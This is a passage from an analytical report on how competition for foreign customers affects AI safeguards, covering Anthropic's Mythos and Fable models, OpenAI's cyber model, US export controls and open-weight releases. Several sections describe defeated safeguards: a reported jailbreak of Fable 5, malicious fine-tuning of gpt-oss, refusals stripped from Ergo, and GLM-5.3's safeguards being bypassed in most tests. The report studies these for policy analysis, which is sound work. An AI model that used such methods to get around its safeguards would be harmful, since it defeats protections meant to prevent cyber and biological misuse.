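OpenAI's offer partly fits the argument that competition for foreign market share loosens safeguards. The company promoted a model built to refuse less in a large foreign market where its main rival was withholding a comparable one. Axios observed that selective access let both companies sell capabilities they considered too dangerous for the public, at a time when both were considering stock-market listings.

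The offer is also defensible as a safety measure. Attackers and defenders study the same software, so anyone who finds a flaw that a European hospital hasn't fixed can exploit it. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. If that forecast was right, withholding a model from European defenders would waste the time they had to prepare. Osborne told the Commission that the aim was to make sure Europe's institutions, utilities and infrastructure were "properly defended". The customers were also mostly public agencies, banks and telephone companies, which have much to lose from cyberattacks.

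The evidence better fits the second reading, that OpenAI was extending an existing arrangement to more countries rather than loosening a rule to win a new market. OpenAI consulted American federal and state officials and began previewing the permissive version before it made the European offer. Its named partners in the preview included American companies such as Cisco and Intel. The default GPT-5.5 kept its standard filters, and there is no sign that OpenAI wrote easier terms for Europeans.

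In June, OpenAI released an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber that scored 85.6% on a test of whether an AI agent can reproduce known software flaws, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model*. OpenAI also announced that it had expanded its partnerships with organisations in France, Germany, Poland and four other countries, and with the EU. The first preview had been about as capable as GPT-5.5 but refused fewer requests, whereas the June version was as capable as the best restricted model. A mistake in vetting could therefore do more harm than before, while OpenAI was adding partners. The expansion would count as loosening if OpenAI did not make its checks stricter as the model improved, and the public evidence doesn't settle whether it did.

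### Washington bars foreign users

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The department acted after learning of a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic later found in tests, however, that weaker public models could do the same work.

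Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. The company objected that a "narrow potential jailbreak" did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). The EU lost its promised access to Mythos within days of the offer (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026).

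Before the letter, the Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It had also advised companies for years that letting foreigners use software over the internet, without giving them the underlying code, was not an export. The letter relied partly on the risk that foreign military intelligence services would obtain the models, but it applied to every foreign person worldwide. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it.

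Some people saw the order as a further attempt by the government to punish Anthropic after its dispute with the Pentagon. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing its own product as dangerous. The Commerce Department put no such controls on OpenAI's updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, which suggests that it did not base the order on capability alone. In late June, however, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners, reportedly at the government's request.

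### The price of getting foreign customers back

The government withdrew the order in stages. On 26 June it allowed some trusted organisations, all American, to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Fortune (2026) reported Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

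During those weeks Anthropic worked with the government to train a stricter filter for Fable 5. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it admitted that the filter would also block more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic also made four commitments to the US government:

- For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give government testers early access to both the model and its safeguards before a broad release.
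- When it finds a serious way around its safeguards or a pattern of misuse, it will quickly inform the government and share the new safeguards for testing.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research on AI security.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary security standard for the industry.

Anthropic added a safeguard so that it could sell to foreigners again. The loosening argument implies the opposite, but here the pressure came from Anthropic's home government, not its customers. European officials wanted access and had no reason to ask for a filter that blocked harmless requests more often. But only the Commerce Department could let Anthropic serve them, and it worried about what foreigners might do with the model. Microsoft similarly needed the department's permission to bring chips into the UAE.

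Anthropic had lost its American users too, so foreign customers were not its only motive. However, the order applied only to foreign nationals. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, it could have kept serving most Americans, and the pressure to satisfy the government would have come almost entirely from lost foreign business and the ban on its own foreign staff.

It is less clear how much the new filter reduced risk. If Anthropic's tests were right, the filter mainly blocked help that people could get from other models. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre judged both the old and the new safeguards to be extremely strong. The filter may have done more to reassure the US government than to prevent attacks, and it had some drawbacks for customers in every country. OpenAI faced no such order and could add European partners while Anthropic's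 models were unavailable. Competition for those customers gave Anthropic a reason to settle quickly by accepting a stricter product.

### ENISA's access, and what it lacks

ENISA did not regain its promised access when the controls ended. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to approved American organisations first and said it was still coordinating with the US government on access for international partners. The government therefore kept influence over which foreigners could use the model, even without a formal ban.

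Euronews reported on 7 July that ENISA had gained restricted access, but the report may have been describing the offer made in June. The Commission did not confirm until 10 September that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that the agency may use the model only for defence. ENISA did not receive the newer Mythos 5.1, and neither did the UK AI Security Institute, which had been among the first outside the United States to test the original Mythos.

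ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Anthropic took more than three months to provide an older version of Mythos. American restrictions and negotiations over security explain some of the delay, but Anthropic does not appear to have dropped its conditions to catch up. It would probably have tried to match OpenAI's offer if fear of losing Europe to OpenAI had been driving its decisions. As of early December, there appears to be no public report that ENISA has received a newer version.

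The episode also affected what the EU wants from providers. On 7 July the Commission published its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In it, the Commission complains that access to leading models depends on "provider-specific and often non-European decisions", according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The Commission and ENISA are due to produce a blueprint by the end of 2026 for how developers should grant access. It will include contingency measures in case a provider or a foreign government withdraws a model, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission announces new action plan to confront cybersecurity challenges*. The plan has no legal force of its own, but it adds to European demands for independence from American suppliers.

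### More users, and whether the checks got weaker

Giving access to more customers who pass the same checks increases risk, since any of them could leak a password or employ a thief, but it does not show that a provider has lowered its standards. A provider weakens its vetting when it makes the checks easier to pass or stops asking who its customers are.

Anthropic and OpenAI both widened access in 2026, and there is no public evidence that either weakened its vetting to do so. Anthropic expanded access from about 50 organisations in April to about 200 in June, and each new member first had to meet its security requirements. ENISA spent months negotiating its terms of access and got a narrower right of use than it might have wanted. OpenAI added account protections as it reduced refusals.

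In August, Anthropic began letting many more customers benefit from Mythos without direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run Mythos 5 in the background to scan a customer's own software. The customer receives a list of flaws with suggested repairs but cannot give the model other instructions, which would make it much harder for a malicious customer to use the model for another purpose. This does more than widen access, because Anthropic can sell to companies it has not vetted for direct use, but the limits on what the product can do replace that vetting.

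Direct access has also grown. On 6 October, Anthropic replaced its earlier verification scheme with a three-level one and moved Glasswing members to a level called Specialized Access. Approved security professionals have fewer requests blocked, much as they do under OpenAI's programme. Anthropic started with a closed model and OpenAI with a public one with adjustable refusals, but their systems are now similar. By December, the newest version, Claude Mythos 5.2, was available to vetted organisations for $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the price Anthropic set for Mythos Preview in April.

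Lower prices and more users will make careful vetting harder to maintain. Anthropic has estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need the most advanced cybersecurity tools. A provider can negotiate separately with 200 members, as Anthropic did with ENISA, but it would have to use forms and software to check most of the applicants in a group of hundreds of thousands. Competition could then affect vetting in ways that were not visible in 2026, because a customer who faces a long wait at one company can apply to the other. Each company's rejection rate, approval time and frequency of revoking access would show whether its checks were getting weaker.

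## Anthropic: customers refused, Gulf investment and the Pentagon dispute

In the summer of 2026, the US government decided which foreigners could use Mythos, but Anthropic had already made three important decisions itself. In September 2025 it stopped selling to companies with majority Chinese owners. The same month, it took money from a Gulf state, after earlier ruling out such investment. In February 2026 it refused to drop two limits on how the American military could use its models, and the Pentagon blacklisted the company.

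Only the ban on Chinese-owned customers directly concerns foreign sales. Gulf investment could give foreign states influence over Anthropic's safeguards. The Pentagon dispute made the company's limits widely known, so foreign buyers' reactions could show whether they favour a provider that keeps its limits.

### Refusing Chinese-owned companies

Anthropic and OpenAI already kept their products out of China, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). But Chinese companies could still buy access to Claude, Anthropic's model, through subsidiaries in places such as Singapore. Anthropic closed that route with a new rule against serving any organisation that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in China or another unsupported region. The rule also covers Russian, Iranian and North Korean owners, and customers who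 reach Claude through a cloud provider, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea*.

Anthropic argued that authoritarian governments can force such companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence agencies. It also feared that the companies would use Claude's answers to train competing models, a technique called distillation. This fear is partly commercial, since a good copy of Claude would take customers from Anthropic.

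An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company revenue in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars" and acknowledged that competitors would probably gain some of the business, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). A loss of $200 million a year would have been about 6% of sales at the time, based on Anthropic's revenue of $787 million in the second quarter of 2025. That was a real sacrifice, but it did not threaten the business of a company that was raising billions from investors.

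Competitors do not seem to have followed Anthropic in restricting sales to Chinese-controlled firms incorporated outside China. In July 2026, Anthropic still described itself as the only leading AI company to do so, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*. A Chinese-owned company in Singapore could presumably still buy from OpenAI.

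Anthropic made its customer vetting stricter even though rivals were ready to serve the customers it turned away and no known law required the change. This is the opposite of what one would expect if competition pushes providers to loosen safeguards. But Chinese-owned firms made up a small part of Anthropic's market, and refusing them also protected its technology from copying. The decision is therefore only modest evidence that Anthropic would refuse a larger customer without a commercial reason.

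### Catching customers who hide their owners

Chinese companies soon found ways around the rule. The payments company Ant gave employees corporate Claude accounts linked to its Singapore entity, according to Free Press Journal's summary of Financial Times findings. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions used through virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. Other companies got access through foreign subsidiaries and Microsoft's Azure cloud. These practices reportedly did not break American or Chinese law, so enforcement falls to Anthropic and the cloud companies that resell its models.

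Anthropic looks for signs such as a computer set to a Chinese time zone, and it tries to shut down services that relay requests through accounts abroad. In April 2026 it also began asking some users for a government identity document and a selfie. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* describes a user who passed a review with a Chinese passport and later lost access, while others with Chinese passports kept theirs. Anthropic had published no totals for identity checks or account closures by 12 November, when its latest policy update took effect.

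A customer's nationality is a poor indicator of whether the rule applies. A Chinese citizen who works for a French company in Paris is eligible, but a Singaporean engineer whose subscription is reimbursed by ByteDance is not. To identify the engineer as ineligible, Anthropic would have to know who reimburses the bill.

Barred customers whom Anthropic fails to detect keep paying, so the rule has probably cost less than the executive estimated, and the company has some reason to enforce it loosely. But it also has a reason to be strict, because it has accused operators linked to Alibaba of using thousands of fake accounts to copy Claude's abilities. Its checks became more intrusive during 2026, which suggests that concern about copying and security outweighed the lost subscriptions.

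### Money from Qatar and Abu Dhabi

In July 2025, *WIRED* obtained a message in which Amodei told employees that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* reports that he acknowledged this would enrich dictators and wrote that he was "not thrilled about it". His reason was that staying among the leading developers is expensive. He estimated that the Middle East had at least $100 billion to invest, and said that keeping up would be "substantially harder" without access to it.

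*Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) reports that Anthropic turned down Saudi money in 2024 on national security grounds. An Emirati firm did acquire shares in the company when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its stake, but Anthropic had not asked for that investment.

Amodei limited the new approach to investments that were "narrowly scoped" and "purely financial", so that investors would gain no leverage over the company. He doubted this would be enough, writing that the hope of money in future rounds could give the investors "some soft power" and that Anthropic might struggle to raise the largest sums without making other concessions.

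He also described a "race to the bottom" in which AI companies gained an advantage by building ever closer ties with Gulf governments. Anthropic would have preferred that all developers stay out, but once its competitors went in, refusing alone put it at a disadvantage. This is a prisoner's dilemma, though the companies were competing for capital rather than customers.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) reported that Anthropic named Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, the Qatar Investment Authority, as a "significant" investor in a $13 billion round in September 2025. Five months later the Abu Dhabi fund MGX co-led a $30 billion round, according to The Circuit's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX co-leads $30 billion funding round in AI startup Anthropic* (2026). MGX also holds shares in OpenAI, and its chair is Sheikh Tahnoon, the UAE's national security adviser.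 The Qatar Investment Authority and MGX then both joined a $65 billion round that valued Anthropic at $965 billion, as Zawya and Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reported.

No safeguard is publicly known to have changed because of these investments. The most likely concession would be private, such as a contract giving an Emirati or Qatari agency looser terms than other customers get, and outsiders might never learn of it. It would also be evidence of the influence of foreign capital, not of competition for customers.

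The investors have little formal power. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed in October to list its shares on the stock market, describes a special share that will give the founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A trust with no financial interest in the company can elect a majority of the board. Neither arrangement prevents the softer influence that worried Amodei, which depends on how badly Anthropic needs the next investment.

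Anthropic's need for Gulf money has probably fallen for now. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. A stock-market listing would also give it many other sources of money. But Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so a weak market for AI shares could make Gulf funds important again.

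### The Pentagon dispute

Before the dispute, American defence and intelligence agencies were using Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, according to AI Spectrum India. Anthropic had loosened its terms for this work but kept bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises a court's account of what followed. In January 2026, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept, and it refused a day before the deadline. OpenAI took a contract with the department.

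In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products within 180 days. According to Fortune (2026), Hegseth had announced that military contractors would have to cut all commercial ties with the company, but Amodei said the designation was narrower.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, with opposite results. In August a federal judge in California called it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case under a different law. That ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar its use in defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment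 for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request still appeared to be pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

The buyer in the Pentagon dispute was Anthropic's own government, so the dispute cannot show how competition for foreign customers affects safeguards. It does support one premise of the argument that such competition loosens them, which is that a government will look for another supplier if it dislikes a limit. The Pentagon also went further than a foreign customer could, because after rejecting Anthropic it discouraged its contractors from using the company.

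### What a foreign government may do with Claude

The two bans at the centre of the dispute are much narrower than Anthropic's ordinary rules. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits all customers from using Claude to develop weapons or for targeting. It also prohibits tracking people without their consent, and names facial recognition, predictive policing and battlefield management as examples. Nobody may use Claude to pick out content for a government to censor. These rules are the same for every country, so an allied army or a foreign police force faces stricter limits by default than the American military did before the dispute.

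However, Anthropic may agree to different terms with "certain governmental customers" if it judges that the contract and its other safeguards are adequate. The clause does not limit such agreements to the United States or commit Anthropic to publishing them.

Anthropic described its first exceptions in a Claude 3-era announcement about versions of Claude for American intelligence agencies and other US government customers. It allowed selected agencies to use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as detecting sabotage campaigns or warning of military action. It kept its other restrictions, including those on weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations. By 2026 the exceptions for American national security customers had grown considerably.

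| Use | Ordinary customers, including foreign ministries | Agencies with the first exceptions | American military before the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign intelligence analysis | Banned if it involves tracking people without their consent | Allowed where the law authorises it | Allowed |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Weapons | Banned | Banned | Partly autonomous systems accepted, fully autonomous ones banned |
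| Choosing content for a government to censor | Banned | Banned | Not publicly known |

No foreign government is publicly known to have an exception. An ally that wanted one could point out that Anthropic had already made large exceptions for the United States. Anthropic would then have to decide whether to trust that ally's laws and courts as much as American ones. If Anthropic refused, the ally might turn to OpenAI or to a model it could run itself.

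The exceptions can leave people outside the United States less protected from American intelligence agencies than from their own police. Under the ordinary policy, French police may not use Claude to track a woman in Lyon without her consent. But an American intelligence agency could use it to analyse her communications if American law authorised that, because the ban that Anthropic defended against the Pentagon protects only Americans.

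Anthropic had therefore already loosened safeguards for a government customer before the dispute. But the known beneficiaries are American, so this is a case of domestic demand. Whether Anthropic wanted the sales, to strengthen American defence, or both, the exceptions are weak evidence of how it would respond to a foreign buyer.

### Did foreign customers reward the refusal?

Nobody has published the sales figures needed to answer this. About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to company documents cited in a Chinese-language Eastmoney report (2026), but that year ended before the dispute became public.

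Total revenue rose steeply after the dispute. The Next Web's *Anthropic's quarterly revenue passed $11.5bn, up more than 14-fold* gives $4.73 billion for the first quarter of 2026 and more than $11.5 billion for the second. If foreign customers had supplied a third of revenue in both quarters, their spending would have risen from about $1.6 billion to $3.8 billion even though their share had not changed. Only an increase in the foreign share would hint that the dispute had attracted buyers abroad. Even then, those buyers may have come for the new models Anthropic released in those months. The growth does show that losing the Pentagon as a customer did not cripple the company.

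Mid-year foreign figures would be especially hard to interpret because the US order on foreign users took two of Anthropic's models off the market in June. A European company might have admired Anthropic for resisting the Pentagon and still decided, a few months later, that depending on an American supplier was too risky.

Governments and state funds kept dealing with Anthropic after the Pentagon's designation. European officials pressed the company for access to Mythos, and NATO joined the programme that provided access, although the United States is NATO's most powerful member. Qatar and Abu Dhabi bought more shares. This suggests that the designation did not deter them, but it is not evidence that they valued Anthropic's limits. The Europeans wanted a tool for finding software flaws, and the funds wanted a stake in a fast-growing company.

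Foreign governments could reasonably draw opposite lessons from the dispute. One is that Anthropic keeps its terms under extreme pressure, which should reassure a buyer who worries that Washington might tell the company how to treat foreign customers. The other is that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it won't perform tasks a customer believes they have paid for. Appeals court judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had reasonably feared this, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. A foreign defence ministry could have the same fear, and it would have less influence over Anthropic than the Pentagon has.

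### Is the stance marketing, or selective?

Some critics regard Anthropic's limits as a way to stand out from competitors. The headline of a Gizmodo article about Anthropic's restrictions on domestic surveillance presented the company as wanting to be the one good AI company in Donald Trump's America. The article reported that Anthropic's policy had fewer exceptions than its competitors'. OpenAI's, for example, restricted "unauthorized monitoring", which might allow any legal surveillance.

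A rule can improve a company's image and still restrict what it does, so a better test of Anthropic's limits is whether it keeps them when they hurt its business. It kept the two bans after the Pentagon threatened it, and it gave up Chinese-owned customers it could have kept by leaving its old rule in place. Both decisions are evidence against the view that the limits are only for show. Anthropic may still have expected to gain more from its reputation than it lost, which is how a company would act if the argument for dependable safeguards is right.

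Anthropic's message to investors fits the marketing explanation less well. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as an attempt to sound like a normal company, playing down both the dangers of AI and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. If Anthropic thought its limits were a major commercial advantage, it would have had good reason to emphasise them there. But a company can advertise its principles to customers while reassuring investors about profits.

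The charge of selective treatment is stronger. Anthropic turns away private companies because their owners are Chinese, yet it takes money from funds that belong to the authoritarian governments of Qatar and Abu Dhabi. The Decoder compared Amodei's memo with his earlier argument that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world. The ban on mass surveillance that Anthropic defended against the Pentagon also excludes most of the world's population from its protection.

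Anthropic can answer part of this. A customer gets the use of Claude, whereas a shareholder with few votes gets a financial return, so the risk that Chinese owners pose does not automatically apply to Gulf investors. The company also argues that using AI to watch a country's own population endangers democratic freedoms, while lawful foreign intelligence helps defend them. This explains why it treats the two kinds of surveillance differently, but it does not address the privacy of foreigners whose messages an American agency reads. Amodei told his staff that he wished Anthropic were not in this situation, but that it needed Gulf money to keep up with competitors that had already taken it. He did not claim that the investments were consistent with his earlier position.

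## Downloadable models and the contest with Chinese developers

A government that dislikes Anthropic's terms, or fears that Washington will cut off its access to Claude, can download a model and run it on its own machines. Many of the best downloadable models are Chinese. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon also offer them, and OpenAI said it hoped to win other countries over from Chinese AI. A company that releases a model's weights gives up several safeguards at once. If foreign competition loosens safeguards anywhere, it should do so with these models, although the companies gave them away and had other reasons to release them.

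### What a developer gives up

| Safeguard | On the developer's own service | After the developer releases the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Customer vetting | The developer can check who is asking for access | Anyone can download the model or copy it from someone else |
| Monitoring | The developer can look for misuse | The developer sees nothing that happens on other people's machines |
| Power to cut off service | The developer can close an account | The developer cannot recall copies |
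| Refusal behaviour | The model's trained refusals work alongside separate filters | The trained refusals remain until someone removes them, and filters exist only if whoever runs the model adds them |
| Usage policy and government-use restrictions | The developer can enforce them by closing accounts | They survive as licence terms, which the developer can enforce only if it learns of a breach |

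Users can remove the remaining refusals through further training, or fine-tuning, because the refusals are stored in parameters that users now control. A joint report by the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China put the computing cost of doing this to one leading Chinese model at "a few thousand dollars". A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, which is harder to undo because an attacker has to teach the model something it never learned.

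Users can easily ignore licence terms. Amazon's licence for Ergo, a model it released on 1 December 2026, forbids users from bypassing the model's safeguards. By the next day, versions without those safeguards were circulating on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, according to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026).

Ergo's size gives some protection against misuse. The smallest official version takes up 626 gigabytes and needs at least four of Nvidia's GB300 chips, so most customers will rent it from a cloud company that can still vet and monitor them. But a ministry or an army can afford the hardware, and customers like these would commit the worst government misuse.

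### OpenAI's reasons for releasing gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Fortune (2025) quoted Sam Altman saying he was excited for the world to build on "an open AI stack created in the United States". OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* was more explicit about foreign governments. It said the company would offer the models through OpenAI for Countries to support a global build-out "on US-led rails", and that for "swing states" they would be "an incentive to build on democratic AI and not autocratic AI".

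This is a much clearer link to foreign adoption than most of the earlier cases provide. OpenAI named the audience, the rival and the product when it released the model. But the language also suited Washington, where the White House had published a plan two weeks earlier encouraging American open-weight models. OpenAI was also under pressure to return to the openness of its nonprofit origins, and it had American as well as Chinese competitors in this market, according to The Star's *OpenAI releases free, downloadable models in competition catch-up* (2025). It would probably have released something like gpt-oss even without the swing states.

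### Training a model to do harm

Since OpenAI could not control the models after release, it tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make them. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call their method "malicious fine-tuning". They trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields:

- *Biology.* They collected tasks related to creating biological threats and used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, while letting it browse the web.
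- *Cybersecurity.* They trained the model as a coding agent on "capture the flag" challenges, exercises in which the player has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data.

They then compared the altered models with closed models and other companies' open models. The altered gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was itself below "High", the danger level at which OpenAI's safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. Compared with existing open models, gpt-oss might slightly increase biological capabilities, but it did not substantially advance them. Wallace and colleagues write that these results contributed to the decision to release the model.

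This test is much better than checking whether the unaltered model refuses, because it was designed on the assumption that the refusals will fail. Its main limits are that OpenAI ran it on its own product, that it covered only two kinds of harm, and that nobody can withdraw the weights if attackers later find better training methods. It also could not address government misuse such as surveillance, which needs no unusual scientific skill.

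Foreign competition can affect release decisions when developers compare their models with other open models. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b on most biology tests. This is a reasonable argument for release, since a model adds little danger if an equally capable one is already available. But it means that each company's release makes the next one easier to justify. If a Chinese developer released a more dangerous model, an American company could use the same comparison to defend releasing one just as dangerous. OpenAI did not have to rely on this argument in 2025, because gpt-oss also stayed below the fixed "High" level. The comparison's influence would be clearer if a company had to decide whether to release a model that reached that level but was no more dangerous than its Chinese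 rivals.

### Amazon's Ergo

Amazon describes Ergo as a model for programming and other business tasks. Matt Wood, chief AI and technology officer of Amazon's cloud division, told Fried (2026), in *Amazon is entering the AI price wars*, that he saw a gap for a capable open model from "a trusted, U.S. based organization". The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) likewise says the intended customers are businesses that want an American alternative to Chinese models.

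Those businesses may well be American. Fried writes about US companies looking for alternatives, and the House committees had published their warning about American firms' use of Chinese models only eleven days before the launch. Amazon also did little at launch for Europeans who want to keep their data in Europe. KIberblick reports that customers who use Ergo through Amazon's European data centres must accept that their requests may be sent anywhere in the world. European buyers can avoid this by running the model themselves, but a company trying hard to win these customers would probably have offered local processing from the start.

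Amazon also had other motives. Amazon (2026) says customers had asked for control and the freedom to customize. Fried points out that Amazon can give the model away and still make money by running it, and can use it to make its own chips more attractive. The licence protects that business by requiring a separate agreement with Amazon for any company that wants to sell access to Ergo as a hosted service and, together with its affiliates, takes in more than $20 million a year.

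Ergo is therefore only weak evidence about competition for foreign markets. Amazon clearly had Chinese developers in mind as rivals, but it may have been competing with them mostly in the United States.

### Meta opens Llama to allied armies

Meta changed a different safeguard, the licence for its Llama models, whose weights it had released since 2023. The licence prohibited military, warfare and espionage uses. In November 2024 Meta announced that American national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama, and it extended the permission to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In September 2025 it added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union.

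Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued in 2024 that democracies would benefit if American open models prevailed over Chinese ones. Meta did change a safeguard, and the beneficiaries included foreign governments that could have downloaded a rival's model. It is less clear that Meta made the change to win those governments over. The American government came first, and supporting it brought political benefits at home. Meta also charged nothing for the models, so it stood to gain influence and wider use rather than revenue from any ministry.

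The exception was also a response to news coverage. Days before the first announcement, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers with military links had built an intelligence tool on an older Llama model. Meta called this unauthorised but had no practical way to stop it. Its ban had restrained the British army, whose lawyers check licences, but not the Chinese army. Dropping the ban for allies therefore probably gave up little protection against hostile armies. But it also removed a limit on allied governments, and people affected by their operations had some interest in keeping that limit.

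Meta has since become more cautious about releasing weights. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, wrote in July 2025 that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open source, but Fried still listed Meta among American suppliers of open-weight models in December 2026. In Amazon's comparison of open models, Muse Spark Open, apparently Meta's, scored 56.6% on a public programming test, compared with 74.2% for Ergo and 77.9% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The military permissions were written for Llama, so an allied army that wants a newer Meta model has to check that model's own terms.

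### How widely people use Chinese models

Nobody can count the users of a model that runs on private machines. The House committees concluded that Chinese open-weight models are already widespread in the American economy but that much of their use is hard to track, partly because companies can adapt and rename a model before building it into other products.

The available figures measure only part of the market:

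- *Downloads.* A study by researchers at MIT and Hugging Face found that Chinese developers had about 17% of downloads of new open models in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American developers. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose nearly 1,000% between January and September of that year, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.
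- *Hosted use.* In the week after its release on 17 October 2026, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service through which programmers reach many companies' models. It processed about 33.6 trillion tokens, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026).

Neither measure gives Chinese models' share of use outside China. Automated systems may download the same model thousands of times, and a ministry that downloads it once may use it for years. OpenRouter's customers are mostly programmers who like to switch between models, so they are probably more price-conscious than a bank or a government. The figures do show that American companies faced real competition in open models by the time they released gpt-oss and Ergo.

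### How well Chinese models resist misuse

Most of the official tests published in 2026 measure Chinese models' capabilities rather than what they refuse to do. On 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute reported that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In September, CAISI had judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity.

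Anthropic published the most recent figures on GLM-5.3's safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques bypassed these safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques never worked on Claude with its safeguards in place. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and favours restricted access, so it had reasons to publicise this result. The comparison also favours a service whose owner controls the filters. But users can apparently get dangerous help from GLM-5.3 fairly easily, even without altering it.

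Other Chinese models have been less capable. In July 2026, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for leading American models, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). In April, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's model was about eight months behind the best available (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*). Weak refusals matter less in a model that has little dangerous skill, so GLM-5.3 is a bigger concern than the earlier models.

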